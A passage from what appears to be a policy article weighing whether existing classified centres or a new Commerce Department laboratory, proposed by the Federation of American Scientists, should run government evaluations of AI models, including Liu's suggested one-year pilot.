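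The existing centres would not solve every problem either. They evidently lack some of the facilities and chips they need, since Liu's budget includes money for both. They would still exclude researchers without clearances, and the public would learn no more from their classified reports than it does now.

The Federation of American Scientists' earlier proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a new centre under the Commerce Department. The centre could recruit from the same pool as the industry, and a developer in dispute with the Pentagon might trust it more. But it would start without approved systems or a cleared workforce, and would probably need well over a year to get them. Liu suggests a smaller one-year pilot at the existing centres if the government can't find the full budget. Even a few real evaluations would show how many of the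 30 days the set-up takes, and whether developers are willing to send their models.
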